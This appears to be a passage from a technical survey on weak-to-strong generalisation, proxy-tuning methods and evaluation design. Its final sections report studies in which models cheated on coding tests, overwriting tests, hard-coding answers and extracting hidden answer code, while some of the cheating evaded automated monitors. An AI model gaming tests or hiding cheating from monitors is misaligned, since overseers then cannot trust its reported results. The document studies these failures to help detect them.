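The accounts so far take the student's representation as given. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the student acquires a useful one. In the paper's model, the right answer depends only on where an input lies along one hidden direction in d-dimensional space, and the curve relating the two has no overall linear or quadratic trend. When d is large, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to the hidden one. Training on a number of examples proportional to d then makes almost no progress, even if every label is correct.

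They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this is close enough to the hidden direction, weak labels can pull the student closer still. Their bound on the squared distance from the truth moves during training from its starting value towards a floor of

(a term that depends on the step size) + 2φ²/μ²

where φ limits how far the supervisor's errors distort the training signal, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the truth. Halving the distortion cuts that part of the floor to a quarter. In simulations, well-initialised students quickly overtook the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level of error. Poorly initialised students never overtook it.

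Yao and colleagues also tested 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. For each copy, they trained a linear layer on preference labels from a supervisor model with about 1 billion parameters. Students built on the earliest copies were less accurate than the supervisor, but those built on later copies overtook it, and their accuracy then levelled off.

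The students' accuracy correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could predict the relevant concept from the pretrained model's representation, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. The classifier's performance predicted student accuracy better than the pretraining loss did. Some of this correlation follows from the setup, because the student was itself a linear layer on the same frozen representation. The result still supports the idea that pretraining makes the truth representable, which the misfit theorem assumes.

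The linear models above produced gains without any pretraining. Yao and colleagues accept that such gains are possible, but argue that pretraining makes them reliable in language models. Their experiments cover only preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show whether the same is true for mathematics and code.

### Errors that remain however much weak data there is

A student that outperforms its supervisor may still never fully learn the target behaviour. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a strong base model as a mixture of behaviours, such as different personas, one of which is the target. The supervisor shows the right persona but makes mistakes. In their example, Falcon-7B, playing a pirate, named John Wayne as the star of a film that actually starred Paul Newman. After the researchers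 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such answers, they asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". It replied in pirate style but gave no rhymes, although it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning.

If η measures how strongly training holds the student near the base model, the student's expected error in their linear model is at least

(1/(1 + η))² · B_supervisor + (η/(1 + η))² · B_base

where the two values of B are the squared biases of the supervisor and the base model. (The full bound has another term, which is never negative.) With η = 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias, and a very large η leaves it with the base model's. If both biases are 0.30, no choice of η brings the bound below 0.15, however many weak labels the developer collects.

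This is consistent with the misfit theorem. The student in this model can represent the supervisor's mistakes, so with η = 0 and enough labels its misfit disappears, and the theorem guarantees no gain. With η = 1, the bound allows the student to do better than the supervisor, but not to match the ground truth.

Somerstep and colleagues propose *label refinement*, in which the base model improves the labels before training. The developer puts some weakly labelled examples in a prompt, has the base model answer new questions in the same way, and then fine-tunes it on these answers. Given examples written in pirate style, GPT-3.5 kept the style but gave the correct answer, Paul Newman. In an idealised version, refinement replaces the weak labels with the closest weighted average of behaviours the base model already has. This is the same geometry as in the misfit theorem, but with a smaller set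 of functions, which excludes more of the supervisor's errors. Refinement works only if the target is in that smaller set.

Refinement leaves errors of its own because the base model has to infer the right behaviour from flawed examples, as Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. If the model still gives a 10% probability to the wrong persona after seeing the examples, about one in ten refined answers comes from that persona, and refining more questions in the same way does not change that share.

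They also describe a procedure that avoids this bias in theory. It separates the base model's behaviours and the supervisor's in the same way, then matches the two sets. It then combines the strong model's version of each behaviour with the proportions found in the weak data. This works only if the behaviours are statistically distinguishable and the supervisor's errors are too small to cause a wrong match.

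Somerstep and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They grouped the base model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak data. It learned the persona without becoming less accurate. Ordinary training on weak labels reduced accuracy, and refinement transferred the persona only partly. But a persona is easy to recognise in text, and the researchers doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

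The choice of examples can also remove the gain. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) consider a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to rely on the background. Unusual backgrounds may be more or less common in the supervisor's labelled data than in the student's unlabelled training data.

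If the shares are equal, enough weak labels always produce a gain in their linear model. More labels help because the student's representation is simpler than the supervisor's and cannot reproduce all the supervisor's errors, much as when the student's features are the bottleneck. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. A supervisor share of 10% and a student share of 50% give a squared difference 16 times as large as shares of 10% and 20%. Balancing only the student's data may therefore make the result worse, because it adds examples on which the supervisor's labels are poor.

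As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models on image benchmarks, and the method does not require knowing which examples are unusual.

### Fitting weak labels compared with optimising a reward

Optimising a proxy reward, like learning from weak labels, depends on not fitting the proxy fully. A student learning from weak labels trains on examples the developer chose, so each of the supervisor's mistakes counts only as often as it occurs in them. A model optimising a reward, however, produces its own outputs, and training makes the ones the reward overrates more common.

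Suppose a proxy scores 1,000 equally good answers, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A student that cannot tell the answers apart learns their average score, which is typically off by about 0.03. Picking the answer with the highest score selects one that the proxy overrates by about 3.2. This does no harm when the answers are equally good. But if the proxy greatly overrates a few bad answers, picking the highest score will tend to select one of them, while the student's average will hardly change.

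Fitting weak labels too closely therefore has a limited cost. For any student, with none of the misfit theorem's assumptions,

√(student's error) ≤ √(supervisor's error) + √misfit

As the misfit falls to zero, the student's error approaches the supervisor's. Overfitting can therefore remove the student's gain, but on similar examples it leaves the student about as good as its supervisor. Reward optimisation has no such lower limit on performance. In the earlier example of a reward model that favours padded answers, the true value fell towards zero as the developer optimised harder.

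The version of the misfit theorem for KL divergence carries over to reward optimisation in a limited way. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, w ∝ π_base · exp(r/β), takes the place of the weak supervisor, and training with the penalty is the same as minimising KL(policy‖w). The ideal policy is defined by the same formula with the true reward in place of r. If the policies that training can reach form a convex set containing the ideal policy, the trained policy is closer to the ideal than w is, by at least KL(policy‖w).

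But this guarantee compares the trained policy with w, not with the base model, and w gets worse as the penalty weakens. In the padded-answer example, w pads 13% of its answers when β = 0.5 and 99.8% when β = 0.1, so being closer to the ideal than w is not much use at β = 0.1. A weak supervisor's labels, by contrast, stay the same however long the student trains on them.

Guarantees for rewards also apply to weak labels, but they cannot explain why a student exceeds the labels it was trained on. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the base policy guesses at random, and the reward is 1 for matching the weak label. This reward has a correlation of 0.4 with correctness. For a student that matches every label, the robust version of the correlated-proxy bound guarantees exactly 70% accuracy. It cannot guarantee more for a student that departs from the labels, because it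 must hold in the worst case, where the departures are mistakes. Under the misfit theorem, departures can count as gains because the theorem assumes the student can represent the truth.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is a relatively safe special case of training on a proxy, because training does not search for the supervisor's mistakes. Success with weak labels is therefore poor evidence that optimising a reward of similar accuracy would be safe.

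The distinction matters most when a developer trains a reward model on weak labels and then optimises a policy against it. The misfit theorem can limit the reward model's average squared error on the answers used to train it. But if the policy produces some of those answers 50 times as often as before, the average squared error can grow to as much as 50 times its original value, for instance from 0.01 to 0.5.

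## Tuning a small model in place of one that cannot be trained

If a developer has good training data but cannot update a large model, they can tune a small proxy model instead and use the change in its predictions to correct the large model's output.

### Adding the small model's change to each prediction

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

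P(token i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

*Proxy-tuning*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2024, adjusts the large model's logits before this step:

s_combined = s_large + (s_small tuned − s_small untuned)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The table gives each model's logits, with the probabilities in brackets.

| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 (67%) | 1 (24%) | 0 (9%) |
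| Small, untuned | 1 (42%) | 1 (42%) | 0 (16%) |
| Small, tuned | 0.5 (16%) | 2 (74%) | 0 (10%) |
| Combined | 1.5 (35%) | 2 (57%) | 0 (8%) |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for token 1 by 0.5 and raised its logit for token 2 by 1. Applying the same changes to the large model's logits makes token 2 its most likely choice. Token 2 is still less likely than in the tuned small model, because the adjusted logits retain the large model's original preference for token 1.

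The developer needs the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, but not its weights. The models must share a vocabulary, though they can come from different families. Both small models have to run alongside the large one whenever it is in use. Judging by parameter counts alone, two models with 7 billion parameters each add about 20% to the computation of one with 70 billion.

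A developer can also multiply the small model's change by a strength α. In the example, token 2 has a probability of 40% with α = 0.5 and 84% with α = 2. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers became more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because a higher α made the model decline to answer more often.

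### How much of the gap it closed

Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 70B with tuned and untuned versions of Llama 2 7B. Over the first five tests in the table, which cover knowledge, reasoning and safety, this on average closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and its directly tuned chat version. The other tests used small models trained on code or on one task. Higher scores are better except for toxic outputs.

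| Test | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Proxy-tuned | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic outputs | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
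| Programming questions | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Trivia, task-specific tuning | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Arithmetic, task-specific tuning | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

The 88% is less impressive because the small tuned model closes about 76% of the same gap by itself. The written TruthfulQA answers also raise the average, because proxy-tuning outperformed direct tuning on them and so closed more than 100% of the gap. The models date from 2023, so the figures are evidence that the method can work but don't predict how well it would work on current models.

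Proxy-tuning worked least well for code. It closed about 30% of the gap to direct tuning on the two programming tests, and on one of them the small model did better alone. The small model's developers had trained it on a large amount of additional code, and Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in code.

By contrast, instruction tuning seems to change mainly how a model uses what it knows. In the 13-billion-parameter model's arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. The changes from tuning a small model may therefore transfer more easily to a large one when tuning draws out an ability the large model already has.

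Liu and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5, whose weights they could not access. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. They trained the small model further on articles retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-3.5's predictions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small model was much less accurate. A developer who did not know the questions in advance would have to train on less relevant articles.

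### When the change does not suit the large model

Proxy-tuning assumes that the large model should change in the same way as the small one. This is reasonable if both models make the same mistake before tuning and the training data corrects it, but less so if their knowledge differs.

Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the large model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. The small model gave it 90% before tuning and 60% afterwards, because training on other questions made it less confident. Proxy-tuning multiplies the large model's odds by the tuned model's odds and divides by the untuned model's:

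(1.5 × 1.5) / 9 = 0.25

The combination therefore gives the correct answer a probability of only 20%, even though the large model and the small tuned model would each have answered correctly alone. The formula applies the small model's drop in confidence to the large model, which had little confidence to begin with.

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that proxy-tuning can do worse than either model alone when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs significantly. Even models from one family can differ enough for the transfer to fail. In *CPT*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on the harder school science questions in ARC, which raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 47.2%. Adding the same change to Llama 2 13B lowered that model's accuracy from 53.9% to 50.2%. Across six datasets, the proxy-tuned larger model averaged 70.58% accuracy and the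 small tuned model alone averaged 70.62%, so using the larger model brought no overall gain.

*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) uses a small model to learn how to replay old training data while a large model learns new tasks, so that the large model forgets less. Before relying on the small model, the researchers trained both models on the same sequence of tasks and compared which tasks each forgot. Even the smallest proxy was informative about the large model, but agreement was weaker in medicine and law. The researchers expect the proxy to be less informative when the large model has specialist knowledge that the small one lacks.

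### Training the small model for the combination

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model to give correct answers by itself, although the developer will only use it as part of a combination. He and colleagues' *Consistent Proxy Tuning* (CPT) trains it on the combined prediction instead:

loss = CE(s_small + α · (s_large − s_small untuned), correct answer)

Only the small model's weights change. With the same α in training and deployment, the developer optimises the formula that will produce the answers.

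Suppose token 2 is the correct answer in the earlier example. Ordinary training computes the loss from the small tuned model's probability for that token, which is 74%. CPT uses the combination's probability, which is only 57%, so its loss is higher and it pushes the small model harder towards token 2. Raising the small model's logit for token 2 from 2 to 3 would raise the combined probability to 79%. If the large model already gives the right answer with high confidence, the loss is low and CPT changes the small model little.

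On the ARC questions, CPT raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 55.9%, reversing the harm from ordinary proxy-tuning, but direct tuning reached 66.2%. Across all six datasets, average accuracy was 70.6% with ordinary proxy-tuning, 73.0% with CPT, and 76.5% with direct tuning. Ordinary proxy-tuning closed 73% of the gap between the untuned large model and the directly tuned one, and CPT closed 84%. On eight image-classification datasets, CPT gained 1.24 percentage points over ordinary proxy-tuning.

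CPT needs the large model's logits for the training examples, and collecting them may cost too much or require sending private data to the model's owner. It also fits the small model to one large model, so if the owner replaces that model, the developer may have to query the new one and train again.

Intermediate Proxy Tuning uses an intermediate model to guide the small model's training, for developers who can query the large model only after deployment. In tests on language modelling, topic classification and question answering, accuracy after transfer was up to 5% higher than with ordinary proxy-tuning, and perplexity was up to 6 points lower. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A 6-point fall would therefore be a much larger improvement from 20 than from 200.

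Those are the largest gains, so a developer should not expect them on every task. The method is presumably also more useful when the intermediate model differs from the small one in the same ways as the target does. For instance, an intermediate model that shares the small model's gaps in medical knowledge would be a poor guide to tuning for a target that doesn't have those gaps.

### Estimating the large model's answers

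If the developer can afford some queries during training, they can estimate the rest. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, do this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from similar examples and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the untuned small model on the training examples. Keep an example only if both its numerical representation and the small model's output differ enough from those of every example already kept.
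2. Query the large model on the examples that remain, and record its logits.
3. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts these logits from the representation of an example.
4. Train the small model with the CPT formula, using the predicted logits in place of the large model's. If a prediction is too uncertain, query the large model instead.

With a single recorded example, the calculation is simple. Let k be the similarity between that example and a new one, from 0 to 1, let s be the recorded logit, and let v be the variance of the noise. Then

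predicted logit = k · s / (1 + v)

uncertainty = 1 − k² / (1 + v)

Suppose s = 2 and v = 0.1. A new example with a similarity of 0.9 gets a predicted logit of 1.64 and an uncertainty of 0.26. Another with a similarity of 0.2 gets a predicted logit of 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.96. If the developer sets the uncertainty limit at 0.5, the method uses the prediction for the first example and queries the large model about the second.

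Xie and colleagues report that this took 1.38% as many queries as CPT. Average accuracy rose from 55.92% for the pretrained models to 86.85%, which is comparable to or better than the accuracy of methods that query the large model throughout. Not all of that rise is due to the surrogate, since ordinary proxy-tuning also improves on an untuned model. But the comparison with CPT supports the claim that most of CPT's queries in these tasks were redundant.

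The savings apply only to training. At deployment, the method still combines all three models' logits, so every answer requires the large model.

### Different vocabularies and text-only access

Models often divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "headache" as a single token while another splits it into "head" and "ache", so the difference between the small models' logits cannot be added token by token to the large model's. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this problem by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. The researchers steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from a different family. The combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned model.

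This still requires predictions from the large model, but many commercial services return only text. In *KnowProxy*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) train the small model to use that text. For example, given the question "Where is known to be a wealth of information?", the large model writes several statements about libraries, and the small model learns to give the correct answer from them.

At deployment, the large model writes several such passages and gives an answer, and the method estimates a confidence score. If the score is high, the method keeps the large model's answer. Otherwise, it queries the small model. In one of the developers' examples, three passages with confidences of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.87 give an overall confidence of 0.70, which matches their product. In another, confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.82 give 0.46.

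On reasoning benchmarks, Lee and colleagues report that their method is competitive with, or better than, methods that use probability distributions. They also found that a small model trained on text from LLaMA could use text from ChatGPT without retraining, so a developer can train the small model on an open model's output and deploy it with a closed one.

Unlike the other methods, KnowProxy uses the large model to supply knowledge and may let the small model give the final answer. Proxy-tuning instead applies what the small model learned to the large model's predictions. KnowProxy suits questions with short answers, but a small model may be unable to write a good long report or program even when given the relevant facts. The method also keeps the large model's answer when that model is confident but wrong.

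### Why the change acts as a reward

Proxy-tuning has a close connection with reinforcement learning. As with the expert and student doctors, the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to π_base · exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that would make a particular tuned model the best policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_tuned(y | x) / π_untuned(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

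Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add to 1. It is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it does not affect which answer has the higher reward. The change in log-probability therefore acts as an *implicit reward*. In the three-token example with β = 1, and leaving out the constant, the reward is log(0.74/0.42) = 0.56 for token 2 and log(0.16/0.42) = −0.94 for token 1. These rewards differ by 1.5, as do the changes in the two tokens' logits, which were 1 and −0.5.

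The formula works no matter how the developer tuned the small model, provided that neither version gives any answer a probability of zero. But the reward it produces reflects what the small model learned, including its mistakes, so it may differ from the reward the developer used to train it.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use this implicit reward to train a strong model. With a KL penalty of strength λ on the strong model, the ideal result is

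π_new ∝ π_strong · (π_weak tuned / π_weak untuned)^(1/γ), where γ = λ/β

For a single token, γ = 1 gives the proxy-tuning formula, and γ = 0.5 is the same as doubling the strength α. Proxy-tuning calculates the adjustment each time it produces a token, while this method trains the adjustment into the strong model's weights. It therefore suits a developer who can train the strong model but wants to avoid running preference training or reinforcement learning on it. The steps are:

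1. Tune a weak model on preferences, and keep a copy from before tuning.
2. For each answer in a fixed dataset, calculate how much tuning changed the weak model's log-probability.
3. Train the strong model so that γ times its own change matches the weak model's.

With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is the average over the dataset of

(1/|y|) · [γ · log(π_new / π_strong) − log(π_weak tuned / π_weak untuned)]²

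The dataset does not need pairs of good and bad answers. Even answers that people had rejected were effective, because the change in the weak model indicates whether each answer should become more or less likely.

The loss leaves out the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so an exact match is not always possible. In the three-token example with γ = 1, matching the change for every token would require probabilities that add up to only 0.74, so training results in a compromise between the tokens.

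Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on summaries, with a simple reward for keeping their length between 20 and 30. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then transferred the resulting change to a model with 7 billion. The larger model met the length limits about as reliably as one trained directly by reinforcement learning. Its summaries had a different distribution of lengths from the small model's, so it was not simply copying the small model.

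The method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a win rate of only 2.4% before its preference training. As in Geng and colleagues' experiments, a difference between two weak models improved a stronger one. The method also outperformed direct preference optimisation on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, though GPT-4o-mini judged those results and the researchers found direct preference optimisation hard to tune.

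In that last experiment γ was 0.1, so a perfect match would multiply the weak model's change in log-probability by ten. This also multiplies the weak model's errors, and a very small γ can push the strong model far from its starting point.

*Proxy OPD* trains the large model on its own outputs, using the change that tuning made to the small model. It compares this with ordinary distillation, in which the large model copies the tuned small model's probabilities. Distillation would pull the large model towards the small one even if tuning had changed nothing, whereas training on the change would then have no effect. In a transfer from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, Proxy OPD outperformed distillation by 8.3 points on mathematics and 3.4 on code. Combining changes from several subjects helped mathematics and code but made instruction-following worse than transferring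 that subject alone. Because the large model learns from its own outputs, it can move towards those that the implicit reward scores too highly, so limiting how far it moves matters more than with a fixed dataset.

The time saved depends on how often the developer reuses the small model. Once the small model had been trained, adapting an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15% of the time of direct reinforcement learning. But the researchers project that the total time would fall by only 15.3% when four large models share one long training run of a small model. By these figures, the small model's run took about as long as 2.8 direct runs, so direct training would be quicker for three large models or fewer.

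### Choosing a method

The developer's access to the large model rules out most of the options.

| What the developer can obtain | Method to try | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for every training example | Consistent Proxy Tuning | Queries are affordable and the data can be shared |
| Logits for a small share of training examples | Gaussian-process surrogate | Many training examples resemble one another |
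| Logits only at deployment | Proxy-tuning, or Intermediate Proxy Tuning if the models know different things | For the latter, a suitable intermediate model |
| Logits, but from a different vocabulary | Byte-level proxy-tuning | Software that converts the predictions |
| Text only | KnowProxy | The small model can answer when given the relevant facts |
| Weights, but direct reinforcement learning is too expensive | Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization or Proxy OPD | A shared vocabulary for Proxy OPD, and several large models to spread its cost |

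Even when logits are available, the models may not be similar enough to combine well. Before building a full system, a developer can test this on a few hundred questions with known answers, comparing the untuned large model, the tuned small model and the two combined. The questions should come from the intended subject, since agreement on general knowledge may not extend to medicine or law. If the combination is worse than the large model alone, a lower α may help. If it is still worse, the developer should train the small model for use in the combination or choose one closer to the target.

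The large model should also have a carefully written prompt in this comparison. Liu and colleagues note that such prompts can come surprisingly close to instruction tuning, although long ones make each query more expensive. If the small tuned model does as well as the combination, as it did on average in He and colleagues' tests of ordinary proxy-tuning, the developer can deploy it alone and avoid paying for queries to the large model.

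## Checking whether the gain reached the target

To find out whether training on a proxy also improved the target, the developer needs a separate measurement and has to plan it before training begins.

### The order of the check

Before training, the developer should reserve tasks for the gold measure and keep them, along with any near-copies, out of the training data. Anyone who chooses the tasks afterwards may favour those that suit the trained model. It also helps to leave half of the reserved tasks unused until the end. If a developer measures ten equally good saved copies of a model, with a standard error of 2 points each, the highest-scoring copy will on average look about 3 points better than it is, so the developer should measure it again on the unused half.

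The base model and the trained model should attempt the same tasks. Suppose the base model solves 200 of 400 coding tasks and the trained model solves 220, a gain of 5 points. If they had attempted different tasks, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the gain could easily be due to chance. When they attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the size of the gain. If the trained model solves 40 tasks that the base model failed, and fails 20 that the base model solved, the standard error is about 1.9 points and chance is a much less likely explanation.

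This comparison shows that the model changed but not why, so the developer also needs a control run, which repeats the training without the ingredient under test. Training on random rewards, for example, shows how much of a gain depended on correct rewards. To isolate the effect of flaws in a proxy, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used two coding environments, one with loopholes in its tests and one with the loopholes patched. It trained several models in each because results vary between runs. Five runs that learned to cheat under the same settings scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misaligned behaviour.

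During training, the developer should plot the gold score against the proxy score. Overoptimisation appears as a downward bend in the curve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks true accuracy in this way while training models on another model's judgements. When the researchers used only 20% of the training data, training reward rose faster, but accuracy on new questions was lower. A developer with few training prompts should therefore measure the gold score more often, on prompts outside the training set.

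The last step is to read the outputs that the proxy rates highest, since these are the most likely to exploit a flaw. Reviewers should see them mixed with ordinary outputs and without the scores. How to check for cheating depends on the loophole. *SimHack* (2026) records coding runs in which models could overwrite the tests, and others in which they could hard-code answers to examples shown in the prompt. Comparing the test files before and after an attempt reveals overwriting, but detecting hard-coded answers requires running the program on other inputs.

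Developers can also include tasks that no honest attempt can pass. The benchmark ImpossibleBench changes the tests of coding problems to contradict the instructions, so a pass is evidence of cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with loopholes. The model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

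Models that had first learned a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on coding tasks during later training. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of gpt-oss-20b's. A low count from a monitor may therefore mean that the cheating has become harder to detect.

### Holding out whole requirements

Held-out tasks can miss the same failures as the training tasks. If every test of a coding assistant checks only a program's output, holding out some of the tests will not reveal that the assistant deletes its users' files. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore propose holding out whole requirements as well as examples.

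They define a requirement as a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss ℓ scores the model's behaviour on an example from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), D is the distribution of examples to test, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. For instance, ℓ could be 1 when the assistant deletes a file without asking, D could be requests to tidy a folder, and τ could be 0.02. Once the average loss is below τ, further improvement gets no extra credit, so writing neater code than required cannot make up for deleting files without asking.

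Let r be the model's true average loss on a requirement. The violation is (r − τ)² if r is above τ, and zero otherwise. The *misalignment gap* is

gap = average violation over all requirements − average violation over the training requirements

Suppose a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on 10% of all requirements. The gap is then 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. A small gap is reassuring only if the training violations are also small, because a model that violates every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

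The equal-allocation theorem gives a sufficient number of tests to estimate the gap to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The developer draws N fresh requirements and tests k new examples of each, then does the same with N random draws from the training requirements. Rounding up,

N = 8 log(4/δ) / ε²

k = 1/ε

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the developer needs 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The tests on training requirements bring the total to 70,120 examples. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or how the developer trained it.

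Even after that much testing, an error of 0.1 would hide the gap of 0.009 in the example above. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples, and the error would still be larger than the gap.

The number of examples per requirement has to grow because noise can look like a violation. Suppose a model's average loss on pass-or-fail examples equals the threshold of 0.5. The true violation is zero, but the average loss on a sample of 10 examples will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance. Samples below the threshold count as zero and cannot offset the samples above it, so the estimate averages 0.0125. Testing more requirements does not remove this bias.

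Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a *multilevel estimator*, which uses small samples for most requirements and large samples for only a few:

1. Score many requirements roughly, using one example each.
2. For fewer requirements, draw two examples. Calculate the violation from both together and subtract the average of the violations from each alone. This estimates how much the rough score should change.
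3. Repeat with four examples, then eight and so on, each time comparing the full sample with its two halves and using fewer requirements.
4. Add the average correction from each level to the average rough score.

The corrections vary less as the samples grow, so a few requirements are enough at the levels with the largest samples. The total number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

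But with the constants in the paper's proof, the multilevel estimator needs fewer examples than equal allocation only when the permitted error is below about 0.0015, where either method needs about 20 billion examples. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the multilevel estimator needs about 4 million examples, 58 times as many as equal allocation.

A third procedure is more practical because it checks only whether the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin γ on more than a share ε of requirements. The developer draws 2 log(1/δ)/ε fresh requirements, tests each on log 2/(2γ²) examples, and accepts the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every one. With ε and γ both 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples. A model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of requirements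 then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

A model that only just meets the thresholds will probably fail at least one by chance, so it needs room to spare. The check's margin of error also has to be small enough for the harm being tested. With a margin of 0.1, the check is not guaranteed to catch an assistant that deletes files in 10% of requests when the limit is 2%. A margin of 0.01 would cover this case, but it needs 3,466 examples per requirement. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the next check needs new requirements.

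All these guarantees assume that the sampled requirements represent what the developer wants. Sixty versions of "handle empty input correctly" would count as sixty requirements but test only one thing. If nobody thought to write a requirement about file deletion, no sample, however large, would test for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones, though it may overlook the same things as the model it tests.

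A developer could also ask users or support staff to write the held-out requirements without seeing the training ones. The theorems would cover only what this second group wrote, and part of any gap might come from differences between the groups. But the check would be more likely to find something the developer forgot.

### When the gold measure is wrong

Even a carefully built gold measure can fail when a model learns to cheat on it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating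 more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Training could increase cheating on the gold measure as well as on the proxy, so a developer measuring transfer should set the counting rule before training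 and apply it equally to the base model.

The tasks can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. After AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

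Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete ones. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults can raise or lower a score, so a developer cannot correct for them by adding a fixed number of points.

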